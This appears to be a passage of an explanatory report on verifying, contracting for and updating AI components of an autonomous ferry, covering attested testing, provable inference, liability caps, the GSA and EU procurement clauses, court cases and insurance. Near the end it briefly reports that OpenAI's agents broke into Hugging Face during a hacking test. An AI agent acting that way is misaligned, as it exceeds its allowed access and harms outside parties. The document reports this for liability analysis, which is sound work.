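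3. Both parties check the signature and the fingerprint. They now know that the agreed program is running and that no one has altered it.
4. The supplier sends its model and the assessor sends its test, each encrypted so that only that program can open them.
5. The program runs the test and releases a signed statement with three items: the fingerprint of the model, the fingerprint of the test and the score.
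6. The integrator later compares the model's fingerprint with that of the software installed on the ferry.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of this kind for *Attestable Audits* (2025) and used it to run standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Secure hardware adds little computing time. In 2024 tests by Zhu, Yin and colleagues, the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 processor slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%.

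Running the test inside a secure processor requires everyone to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read secrets from the memory of current Intel and AMD secure processors. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign the processor's statements. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which the supplier has if the test runs in its own data centre. The parties should therefore run the test on a machine that neither of them controls.

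The second technology, the zero-knowledge proof, replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. It lets one party prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. For a model, those secret numbers are its weights, which the developer sets by training. The main steps are:

1. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment, before it sees the test. It can't change the model afterwards without changing the commitment.
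2. The assessor sends the test questions, and the supplier runs the model on them.
3. The supplier's software writes the whole calculation as a long series of equations, and encodes it so that one false step would cause errors throughout the record.
4. A formula selects random places in the record that the supplier could not have predicted, and the supplier reveals masked values there. These are enough to expose a false step with near certainty, but give away nothing about the weights.
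5. Anyone can check the resulting proof on an ordinary computer without running the model.

The test can stay secret from the public if the proof also covers the scoring and shows only the test's fingerprint. The supplier still sees the questions, because it has to run the model on them, so an assessor who wants to reuse a test should prefer secure hardware.

The most advanced provable inference prototype for large models is FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers from several universities and companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users today can't check whether a reply came from the model they asked for, a cheaper one, or an attacker. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, adds that outside evaluators can't confirm that the model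 they tested is the one in service.

Anthropic tried FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active at a time. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to create and covers about 16 million requests. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one request can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

| Measure | FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick |
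|---|---|
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Computing cost compared with an ordinary reply | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

Few providers would prove every reply when each proof takes that much computation, but proving a set of tests is feasible. If the harbour radio model needed 30,000 tests of 1,024 tokens each, one H100 could produce the proofs in about 78 hours. The proofs would take up roughly 560 gigabytes, and a computer running 24 checks in parallel could verify them in about seven hours.

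Once the ferry is in service, the integrator could ask for proofs of a small random sample of replies. FlashProve creates its proofs after the reply, so the provider needn't know in advance which replies the integrator will pick. If the provider secretly sent 5% of the messages to a cheaper model, a random check of 100 replies would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one from that model. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to the computing cost.

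FlashProve is still a research prototype. Its designers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that a false statement will not pass the check, but according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand. The proof also covers only the model's calculation, not whether the radio receiver picked up the whole message or the supervisor saw the summary.

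Neither secure hardware nor a zero-knowledge proof shows that the supplier ran the right test. Either could certify 30,000 flawless crossings in dry weather, and the ferry could still hit a kayak in the rain. They also would not reveal whether the supplier had run nine earlier sets of tests without disclosing them. The assessor therefore has to choose the test, using the contract's assumptions and the operator's own records of weather and traffic. The assessor should reveal the test only after the supplier has committed to a model, and should accept the first result.

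## Dividing liability through contracts and law

A passed test shows that the boat-recognition software met its guarantee when the assessor checked it. If the software later fails, the commercial contract determines who repairs it, who pays for cancelled crossings, and who pays after a collision. These terms also affect how hard each party tries to prevent a failure, because a supplier that will pay little for an accident has little financial reason to avoid one.

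### Five terms that can support or weaken a guarantee

| Term | Meaning | Supports the assurance contract if | Weakens it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | A promise that a product has a stated quality, with compensation if it does not | It repeats the technical guarantee, including the figures | The supplier promises only that the software matches a manual it can rewrite |
| Indemnity | A promise to cover another party's losses from a stated event, often claims by outsiders | The supplier covers claims that result from a broken guarantee | The integrator covers the supplier even for the supplier's own errors |
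| Liability cap | A limit on what one party can owe the other | It is high enough to make prevention worthwhile | Paying up to the cap costs less than preventing the harm |
| Exclusion | A type of loss or use for which a party owes nothing | It matches an assumption, such as no use in fog | It covers all safety-critical uses, and the ferry has no other kind |
| Flow-down | A duty to put a term into contracts with one's own suppliers | It reaches the firm that can do what the term requires | It reaches a firm that lacks the necessary control or information |

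Engineers usually negotiate the guarantee and lawyers negotiate the liability terms, so a contract can contain both a precise promise of accuracy and an exclusion that makes the promise worthless. Someone has to read the two together to catch such conflicts.

Contracts also need to cover the assumptions behind a guarantee. If a supplier's guarantee assumes clean lenses and the lenses were dirty, the supplier owes nothing. The integrator therefore needs a promise from the operator to clean the lenses and a record of whether it did. Without the record, the supplier can blame dirty lenses after any collision, and nobody can prove otherwise.

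### Turning a guarantee into an enforceable term

To be enforceable in practice, a guarantee needs a measure, a test and a remedy. In the earlier example, one option was for the supplier to sell better sensors and guarantee an error of at most 3 metres in rain, a promise that would realistically cover 99.9% of images. With invented details, the term could be:

- **Measure:** the distance between a boat's nearest point as the software reports it and as a survey laser on the quay records it, in 2 to 10 millimetres of rain an hour.
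- **Test:** the assessor picks one image at random from each of 3,000 wet crossings with another boat nearby. The software passes if the error exceeds 3 metres in no more than six of them.
- **Remedy:** after a failure, the operator switches to the wider safety margin at once and the supplier pays it €6,000 a year. The supplier has 90 days to correct the software. If it fails again, the integrator can return the sensors for a refund.

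The €6,000 is the income the operator loses each year with the wider margin in the earlier example. By agreeing on the sum beforehand, the parties avoid an argument about losses, and the ferry becomes safer before anyone has admitted fault.

The number of errors allowed determines who bears the risk of chance variation. Software that exactly meets the guarantee will average three large errors in 3,000 images, but it will sometimes make one or five. If the errors are independent, the chances are as follows.

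| Large errors allowed | Chance that software at the promised rate fails | Chance that software twice as bad passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 3,000 images | 35% | 15% |
| 6 in 3,000 images | 3% | 61% |
| 18 in 12,000 images | 4% | 13% |

The longest test is the fairest to both sides, but it would take at least two years because the ferry makes only about 6,000 wet crossings a year. Even the shorter test takes six months. The integrator should hold back part of the price until the test is over.

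### Why a capped supplier leaves a fault in place

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a weakness in the boat-recognition software creates a 10% chance, over the ferry's working life, of an accident costing €100 million. The expected harm is €10 million. The contract caps the supplier's liability at €1 million. A fix would cost the supplier €2 million and halve the chance of the accident. The fix is worth making, since it would prevent €5 million of expected harm.

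The supplier will still decline the €2 million fix, because it can never owe more than €1 million. The fix lowers the supplier's chance of paying that €1 million by only five percentage points, which is worth €50,000. If the harm came as many small accidents adding up to €10 million, the supplier would save nothing, because it would owe the full €1 million with or without the fix.

| Arrangement | Supplier's expected cost without the fix | With the fix | Does the supplier make the fix? |
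|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of €1 million | €0.1 million | €2.05 million | No |
| Cap of €10 million | €1 million | €2.5 million | No |
| Cap of €50 million | €5 million | €4.5 million | Yes |
| Cap of €1 million, others pay for the fix | €0.1 million | €0.05 million | Yes |
| Cap of €1 million, no sale without the fix | Loss of the sale | €2.05 million | Yes, if the sale is worth more than that |

If the supplier's liability is capped at €10 million, which equals the expected harm, the fix saves it only €500,000. The cap has to exceed €40 million before the fix pays for itself. The supplier will raise its price to cover the added risk. Even if its contract required it to pay €50 million, a small firm could do so only with insurance or the backing of a larger company.

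Sharing the cost avoids this problem. The fix saves everyone else €4.95 million, so they could pay for all of it and still save money. But the integrator and the operator will count only the harm they expect to have to pay for, so they will leave out any part of the loss that a kayaker's family would bear. The integrator also has to check that the fix works and costs €2 million.

A condition of purchase takes effect before any accident and doesn't require a lawsuit. It works only if the buyer can turn to another supplier and can test for the fix. It is probably the best of the three options for weaknesses the parties already know about. A higher liability cap is more useful for weaknesses nobody has found yet, because it gives the supplier a reason to look for them.

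The example leaves out reputation, which may matter more to a supplier than its liability. Courts in many jurisdictions also refuse to enforce a liability cap for deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, so a supplier that knows about a dangerous fault and hides it may lose the cap's protection.

### The US government's AI clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, spent much of 2026 deciding how far down the supply chain its AI contract terms should apply. It acted under a White House budget office memo on buying AI, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

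GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined a service provider as anyone outside the contract who "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system". It made the contractor responsible for every service provider's compliance with the clause, including providers that were not its subcontractors. If the government ended the contract because the AI violated the draft's "Unbiased AI Principles", the contractor had to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system, with no cap. The draft also gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing a request because of a provider's own policies. Anthropic had refused similar terms from the Pentagon in February.

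In June, GSA dropped that licence and replaced the single category of service provider with four roles. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) sets out the definitions. The last column gives invented examples for a benefits office chatbot.

| Role in the June draft | What the firm does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the underlying model | The company that trained the language model |
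| System operator | Hosts and runs the model | The cloud provider |
| System integrator | Selects, configures and adapts the model for a particular use | The consultancy that wrote its instructions and connected it to the benefits rules |
| Service provider | Delivers the finished product to government users | The firm that sells the chatbot to the office |

Each role had its own flow-down clause, and the contractor had to work out which roles each of its vendors filled. The contractor owed removal costs only if it had received written notice of the problem and failed to correct it. A contracting officer would cap those costs in advance at a percentage of the contract's value. The draft also protected source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure.

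Contractors objected that they still had to answer for firms they could not control. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, noted that some providers might not know they were supporting a federal contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors only integrate or use a model. It said they cannot guarantee the model's neutrality, stop the provider's staff from reviewing content, or get a large provider to change its standard terms. The ferry's responsibility table also assigned a duty without the means to carry it out. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called it unworkable to flow the requirements down to developers of open-weight models, who publish their models for anyone to download and may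 never deal with the contractor.

The coalition asked GSA to excuse contractors for breaches caused by a provider's refusal to cooperate. That would be fair to a small contractor, but it would also remove most of the pressure on the provider, since neither would face consequences for the refusal. A contractor that remains liable has a reason to choose a more cooperative provider, if there is one.

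GSA released the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. The four roles are gone, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause now flows down to subcontractors that handle government data and help to design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. The contractor must:

- use its best efforts to vet and oversee these subcontractors
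- report a material violation within 72 hours
- show that it has complied, using the flow-down terms, statements from subcontractors and records of its checks

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors remain responsible for implementing the policy's AI clause, but that GSA capped their liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. On a $4 million order, a contractor would owe at most $1 million for removal. The clause also has terms on changes to the model, and it covers only AI that the government is buying, not tools that contractors use internally.

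GSA said it made the revisions to cut duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and duties, and make the clause more commercially workable. Its June questions to the public show that it wanted the clause to reach beyond the contractor because it worried that someone could covertly change a model in ways that affect government data or decisions while the contracting company stayed the same.

The new limit on flow-down follows a principle that the chipmaker Nvidia proposed: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The principle makes sense for confidentiality, because a developer that never receives the data cannot leak it, but it works less well for accuracy. A developer that publishes an open-weight model and never handles government data appears to owe nothing under the clause, although its training choices may cause the chatbot's mistakes. The contractor has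 to find those mistakes by testing.

Some of the clause's other terms are too vague to measure. The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. A contractor can't design a test for it, yet the government may suspend use of the model at any time. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still expected parts of the clause to hamper technology companies.

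GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its published purchasing rules, and has not yet made it a permanent regulation. The deviation remains in force until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

### The EU's model clauses for buying AI

The EU has taken a less forceful approach. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published voluntary model clauses that any public body can attach to a contract for an AI system. The March 2025 edition has a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others.

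The full version turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into duties the supplier owes the buyer, covering risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The buyer may audit the supplier's compliance. This gives a city its own contractual claim against the supplier, so it doesn't have to wait for a regulator to act. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties, but a buyer can use the clauses to get much of the same protection sooner.

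The clauses leave the liability cap, price and payment schedule to the main agreement. A city could therefore adopt every clause and still sign a main agreement that limits the supplier's liability to one month's fees. The annexes have space for the system's intended purpose and required accuracy, but the buyer has to fill them in. A buyer that writes only "appropriate accuracy" has the same problem as the contractor facing a test for ideological content.

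GSA's clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, which the EU's clauses can do only if the buyer negotiates for it. But the EU's clauses require more evidence about how the system works and how it might harm people, while GSA's clause mainly protects data. A ferry operator would do better to start from the EU's clauses and add its own measures, remedies and liability cap.

### What a contract cannot take away from injured people

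A kayaker injured by the ferry has not signed any of these contracts, so a €1 million cap between the supplier and the integrator does not limit what the kayaker can claim from either of them. An indemnity only determines which company pays in the end. If the company that gave the indemnity is bankrupt, the company that relied on it still has to pay the kayaker.

Passengers accept terms when they buy a ticket, but the law limits those terms. In the UK, for instance, a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

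The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further. It applies through national laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market, so the directive would cover the ferry in Trondheim once Norway adopts it. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The main changes for AI-enabled systems are:

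- Software counts as a product, whether it is installed on a machine or supplied over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.
- A component's maker is liable, alongside the maker of the whole product, if a defect in the component made the product defective. It has a defence if the fault lay in the product's design or in the product maker's instructions.
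- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person.

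Under the rule on disclosure, a supplier that withholds a list of failures from a court could lose the case, even if withholding it from the integrator helped to close the sale. A careful supplier can use its part of the safety case as a defence. Some firms may respond to the rule by writing less down, so the integrator should state in the contract which test records the supplier has to keep.

When several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can recover the full amount from any one of them. Suppose a court awards a kayaker €4 million, and the software supplier and the integrator agree that the software was 75% to blame. The kayaker can still collect all €4 million from the integrator, which would normally recover €3 million from the supplier. If their contract caps the supplier's liability at €1 million, the integrator pays €3 million, including €2 million of the supplier's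 share, so it has good reason to test the software before relying on it. The directive also expressly lets a product's maker agree not to recover money from a small software company, so some start-ups may ask for such a waiver.

The directive protects people, not companies, so the operator's contracts determine whether it can recover lost income. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. The operator is not liable under the directive merely for running the ferry, but it could be if it substantially modified the ferry without the maker's involvement. Otherwise, a claim against the operator depends on other national or maritime law.

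### How US courts have divided fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to divide responsibility between a driver and the company that built the car's driver-assistance system. In 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot switched on drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the parked car. The driver had bent down to look for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator.

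The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads. In assurance-contract terms, Tesla stated an assumption in the manual but did not design the car to enforce it. In August 2025, the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages.

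In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said that it would appeal.

Under Florida's rules, Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not fall when someone else's conduct also contributed to the harm, so Tesla could have owed the full compensation if the car was defective. European courts rarely add large punitive damages, however. The outcome of such a case can also depend on evidence that one party holds. After Tesla said it could not find the crash data, the victims' lawyers had to hire an expert to recover it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the data.

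Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the company, its founders and Google, which was further up the supply chain. She argued that Google was liable as a component maker because its technology lay behind the chatbot. In the US, the maker of a non-defective component is not usually liable for a defect in someone else's product, but it can be if it was substantially involved in integrating the component. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida found Garcia's allegations against Google plausible enough for the claim to proceed.

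The families and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible. Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy, and the headline of a November alert by Crowell & Moring concerns a privacy ombudsman whom a judge appointed in that case. If an injured person can sue only the company that sold the product, that company may have no money left, so claims against component makers matter more.

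The rule on integration could discourage developers from helping to make a system safe. If a developer's engineers help the ferry's integrator adapt a model to local traffic, the developer may increase its legal risk. Selling the same model with only a manual may reduce that risk, but the ferry would be less safe. The integrator could offset this by indemnifying the developer for support the integrator requests, but not for faults in the model itself.

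California's suit against OpenAI concerns people and companies that had no contract with the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. California sued on 16 November, and the case has only just begun. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI made and ran the agents, so blaming an integrator or an operator would be harder than in the other two cases.

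### What insurers cover, and whether they reward assurance

The companies that pay these claims usually hope an insurer will reimburse them. Many ordinary business policies do not mention AI, so an insurer and its customer may disagree about whether an AI error is covered. Some insurers have settled the question by excluding such errors. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. For certain professional and management liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley had drafted a much broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

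A ferry company has to read its insurance policy alongside its contracts. A supplier might accept a liability cap of €50 million because it expects its insurer to pay, without noticing that the policy excludes the only product the supplier sells. If a policy excludes only generative AI, it may still cover the boat-recognition software but not the language model that summarises radio messages.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered insurance against AI performance failures since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that can pay out when a model performs worse than it did when first assessed. Like an integrator, such an insurer needs a measure, a test and a record of how the model performed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links its cover to an audit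 against its own safety standard.

Such assessments could lower premiums for safer products, but only if the insurer can tell which products are safer. In the example of the €100 million accident, a policy covering the entire loss would have to cost at least €10 million without the fix and €5 million with it. If the insurer can verify the fix, a buyer that pays €2 million for it saves €3 million overall. Otherwise, the insurer may charge every buyer a premium in between, with no discount for the fix.

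The discount may also go to the wrong party. The operator would probably buy the ferry's insurance, but the supplier would have to improve the software. The operator would need to pass on part of its saving to the supplier, perhaps by paying a higher price for software that has passed the assessor's tests. AI insurers have few past claims on which to base prices, so a low premium may reflect competition for customers more than safety.

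Under a 2018 UK law, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim therefore doesn't have to work out which component failed. A maritime authority could require the ferry's operator to buy similar cover, so that the insurer would pay an injured kayaker while the operator, the integrator and their suppliers disputed who was at fault.

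## Keeping the assurance valid after updates and incidents

A liability cap or an insurance policy still applies after the software is updated, but test results apply only to the version tested. The ferry's boat-recognition software will probably change more often than any other part, because its supplier keeps collecting images and retraining the model. After each change, the parties have to work out which of their evidence still applies to the new version.

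### How an update can undo another party's evidence

Suppose the supplier releases a new sensing model. It sends the planning software messages in the same format as before, and its largest position error falls from 3 metres to 2. But it does this by averaging over successive images, so its data can be 1.5 seconds old instead of 0.5. A kayak moving at 2 metres per second travels 3 metres in 1.5 seconds.

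In the earlier example, the planning software kept the ferry 14 metres from the calculated positions of other boats: 10 for the required distance, 3 for sensing errors and 1 for everything else. That last metre is only enough to cover a kayak's movement in half a second. With the new model, the kayak can be 5 metres from its reported position, 2 because of sensing errors and 3 because of movement, so it could be only 9 metres from the ferry. The ferry is now less safe, even though the new model is more accurate and the interface hasn't changed.

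If the parties have added the missing limit on data age to their assurance contract, the new model violates its guarantee and the integrator can reject it.

How much evidence remains valid after an update depends on how the parties produced it. If the planning software's supplier ran its simulations with the old sensing model, the results are weak evidence of how the planning software will cope with the new one. If the supplier simulated the full range of errors that the contract allows, the results remain valid for any sensing model whose errors stay within that range. This takes more work at first, but less in total after several updates. Trials of the whole ferry always use particular component versions, so the integrator has to repeat some trials after an update.

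Frequent updates also limit how much can be learned about each version from its use on the river. The ferry makes about 40,000 crossings a year, so with monthly updates each version makes about 3,300. Even 3,300 crossings without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,100 per crossing.

### Why hosted models make this common

The ferry's sensing model changes only when someone installs a new one, but the language model that summarises harbour radio messages may run on its provider's computers, where the provider can change it for every customer at once.

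*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of answers to coding problems that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version put formatting marks around the code. A product that ran the code directly would have stopped working, even though the model had not necessarily become worse at programming.

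Many providers now offer dated versions that stay available until a retirement date. Zava (2026) gives a recent example in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tools on the same day, so some customers faced losing both a model and their usual way of testing its replacement.

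A version name also gives little information about where a model came from. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) explains that companies routinely adapt models, distil them into smaller ones and relabel them, and that the documentation often omits the original model. A supplier may therefore not realise that its product depends on a model that has changed.

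### A procedure for changes

1. Identify the version. The supplier gives each release a number and a digital fingerprint covering the model, its settings and the surrounding program. The ferry checks the fingerprint when it starts up.
2. Notify the other parties. The supplier states what changed, why, how it tested the change and what got worse.
3. Find what the change affects. The integrator looks up every guarantee and refinement that relies on evidence from the old version, and follows the links from there.
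4. Retest those guarantees and refinements, then run some trials of the whole system to look for effects that nobody predicted.
5. Keep the old version in service until the integrator and the operator accept the new one, and keep a copy afterwards in case they need to go back.

The integrator usually can't take a fingerprint of a hosted model, but it can send the model the same 100 test messages every day and look for changes in the answers. This test would reveal a change in format at once, but would have only a 1% chance each day of revealing a fault that affects one message in 10,000.

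For the sensing model, the integrator can save time by running the new version silently beside the old one. If their outputs differ noticeably on 40 of a month's 3,300 crossings, engineers can study those 40. This comparison can't show how the ferry would have moved if it had followed the new model, and it won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

The parties can also agree in advance on changes that need less scrutiny. The US Food and Drug Administration allows this for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the intended changes, their risks, and how it will develop and test them. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The ferry's parties might let the supplier retrain its model on new images from the same cameras if the retrained model passes a fixed set of tests. Such a plan would not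 cover a model that averages over successive images.

For the new sensing model, the work would divide roughly as follows, using the module numbers from the ferry's safety case.

| Party | Must redo | Can normally keep |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the sensing software | Accuracy and timing tests for modules 4 and 5, and its list of assumptions | Its record with the old version, labelled as such |
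| Integrator | Links 9 and 10, some trials of the whole ferry, the check that the main and backup cameras don't share a model, and its approval of module 1 | Links 8, 11 and 12 |
| Supplier of the planning software | Nothing if links 9 and 10 hold; otherwise module 3 and perhaps module 2 | Tests that covered the full range of errors in the contract |
| Supplier of the dynamic positioning system | Nothing | Module 6 |
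| Operator | Comparison of the new assumptions with local weather and traffic, and training if the alarms change | Module 7, the route and the minimum distance |
| Assessor | A random sample of the new tests, on the version with the new fingerprint | Its review of unchanged modules |
| Maritime authority | Its decision on whether the existing permission covers the change | Conditions that do not concern sensing |

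Here link 9 fails because the data are too old. The supplier could average over fewer images, or the planning software could keep 15 metres away. The parties could also keep the old model. The supplier may resist keeping it because it would have to maintain two versions, while the other parties would bear most of the cost of retesting the new one. The commercial contract should therefore make the supplier pay for retesting when it makes a change that nobody else requested.

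### What the US clause requires when a model changes

GSA's March 2026 draft of its AI procurement clause required contractors to use "reasonable effort" to let the government try a successor model alongside the old one. The trial period was at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The draft did not define "major" or "minor", so a provider could halve the minimum trial period by calling an update minor.

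According to Zava, the final clause keeps the 30-day and 15-day periods and the "reasonable efforts" qualification. The government therefore has no guaranteed right to either period. The law firm PilieroMazza described the same terms in the June draft as "far less burdensome than the prior version", but the March draft already required only reasonable effort.

| Situation | Contractor's duty in the final clause | Weakness |
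|---|---|---|
| The contractor replaces or discontinues a model | Reasonable efforts to provide access to the successor and its documentation for 30 or 15 days before the change | Access is not guaranteed |
| Another company retires the model | Notice within five business days of hearing from that company, and best efforts to provide the successor once it is available | The other company sets the date |
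| A change makes answers less accurate or weakens the safeguards | Notice within seven calendar days of identifying the change, with its purpose, the tests used and the harm found | The change may already have been in service for months |
| The government wants to test the system | Best efforts to provide tools for automated tests of the system as its users have it | The government needs tests of its own |

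The seven-day rule gives a contractor a reason not to look for problems, because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies one. The government's right to run its own tests partly offsets this incentive. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the combination of notice, access to the successor and buyer-run tests. These buyers would also need to settle when the trial period starts and have their test cases ready by then.

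The retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how the deadlines could combine. A contractor that took the full five business days to notify its customer would have done so on 7 October, 54 days before the model was retired. That would still have left time for a 30-day trial if the successor was available by the end of October.

### The suppliers' case against long parallel support

TechNet's *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026), the technology industry's response to the March draft, argued that the clause as a whole would force contractors to maintain a separate product for the government, which new companies would be least able to do. Providers run commercial AI on shared infrastructure and deliver security fixes and improvements to all customers together, which keeps the service consistent and cheap. BSA, objecting to the ownership rules, warned that products built specially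 for the government might get updates less often.

Parallel support costs a provider more the longer it lasts. Suppose a provider releases a new version every six weeks. If it supports each one for a year, it has to run about nine versions at once and test every security fix on all of them. With a 30-day overlap, it never has to run more than two. The industry's argument is therefore much stronger against a year of support than against a month.

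Integrators have a different complaint. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that a contractor cannot make a model's developer give advance notice of a change, and often learns of one only if the developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to limit the duty to changes the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from information disclosed by the developer or the system's operator. Under that wording, a contractor would not have to run its own tests to detect changes, even though a few test messages a day would cost very little.

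For safety functions, 30 days may be far too short. The ferry's accuracy test in rain takes at least six months, so the integrator should avoid hosted models for anything that test covers. It could instead buy the right to run its own copy and pay the supplier for security fixes. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that the integrator has downloaded, but somebody still has to fix its security problems.

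Sometimes the old version is more dangerous than the new one, for example when attackers have learned how to take control of it. The parties should decide beforehand how the ferry will run between an urgent fix and the end of normal testing, perhaps only in daylight and with a crew member on board.

### Checking the assumptions while the ferry runs

The assumptions in a contract can also become false without anyone changing any software. The following checks, with invented limits, would catch some such cases.

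| Assumption | Check in service | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry is running the approved version | Fingerprint at start-up | Stay at the quay |
| The lenses are clean and rain is below the limit | Test pattern on the quay, rain gauge | Widen the margin or stop |
| Position errors are within the guarantee | Comparison with radar on each crossing and with a survey laser each week | Widen the margin and inform the supplier |
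| Data are at most half a second old | Times recorded in each message | Slow down, then stop |
| Traffic resembles the test traffic | Log of new kinds of craft and of objects the software could not classify | Restrict the hours until the supplier has run new tests |
| The shore supervisor can take over | Radio checks and practice alarms | No crossings without crew |

Comparing camera and radar data won't reveal a swimmer both miss. Supervisors, passengers and people on the river may notice such failures first, so the operator should record their reports alongside the results of the automatic checks.

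Most of this information belongs to the operator, but the suppliers need some of it to find faults, and ownership terms can limit their use of it. GSA's March draft gave the government ownership of logs that contained its data or showed how it used the system, and barred contractors from using them to improve products for other customers. TechNet objected that providers need logs and usage records to keep a service reliable and secure. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the final clause excludes more technical information from government ownership. Will adds that support and security firms may see government data, but only as far as the contract's work requires.

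On the ferry, the question of who may see each kind of record matters more than who owns it:

- The operator keeps all recordings and is responsible for the privacy of the people in them.
- Each supplier sees the failures of its own component, with faces blurred, and may use them to correct it.
- The integrator sees the version, timing and error figures for every component.
- The assessor and the maritime authority can see everything, including what one supplier may not show another.

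### Certificates with conditions

Software can check some of these assumptions several times a second. *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013) proposes a way to do this using conditional safety certificates. These certificates suit equipment from different manufacturers that users connect in the field, such as a tractor and the machine it pulls.

A certificate lists the alternative guarantees a component can give. Each guarantee has conditions, which are either guarantees from other components or facts the system can check as it runs. Engineers write and approve the certificates beforehand. The running system then works out which conditions are true, starting with components that depend on no others, and uses the strongest guarantee available. For the ferry, the certificates might contain the following.

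| Component | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing software | Error of at most 3 metres | Approved version, clean lenses, less than 2 millimetres of rain an hour |
| Sensing software | Error of at most 5 metres | Approved version, clean lenses, less than 10 millimetres of rain an hour |
| Planning software | Safe distance with a 14-metre margin | 3-metre sensing guarantee, accurate positioning |
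| Planning software | Safe distance with a 16-metre margin | 5-metre sensing guarantee, accurate positioning |
| Planning software | Ferry stops and holds its position | Accurate positioning |

If the rain increases from 1 to 5 millimetres an hour, the sensing software can no longer guarantee 3 metres, so the planning software switches to the 16-metre margin. If salt then covers a lens, no sensing guarantee remains and the ferry stops. If someone installs an unapproved update, the ferry does not leave the quay.

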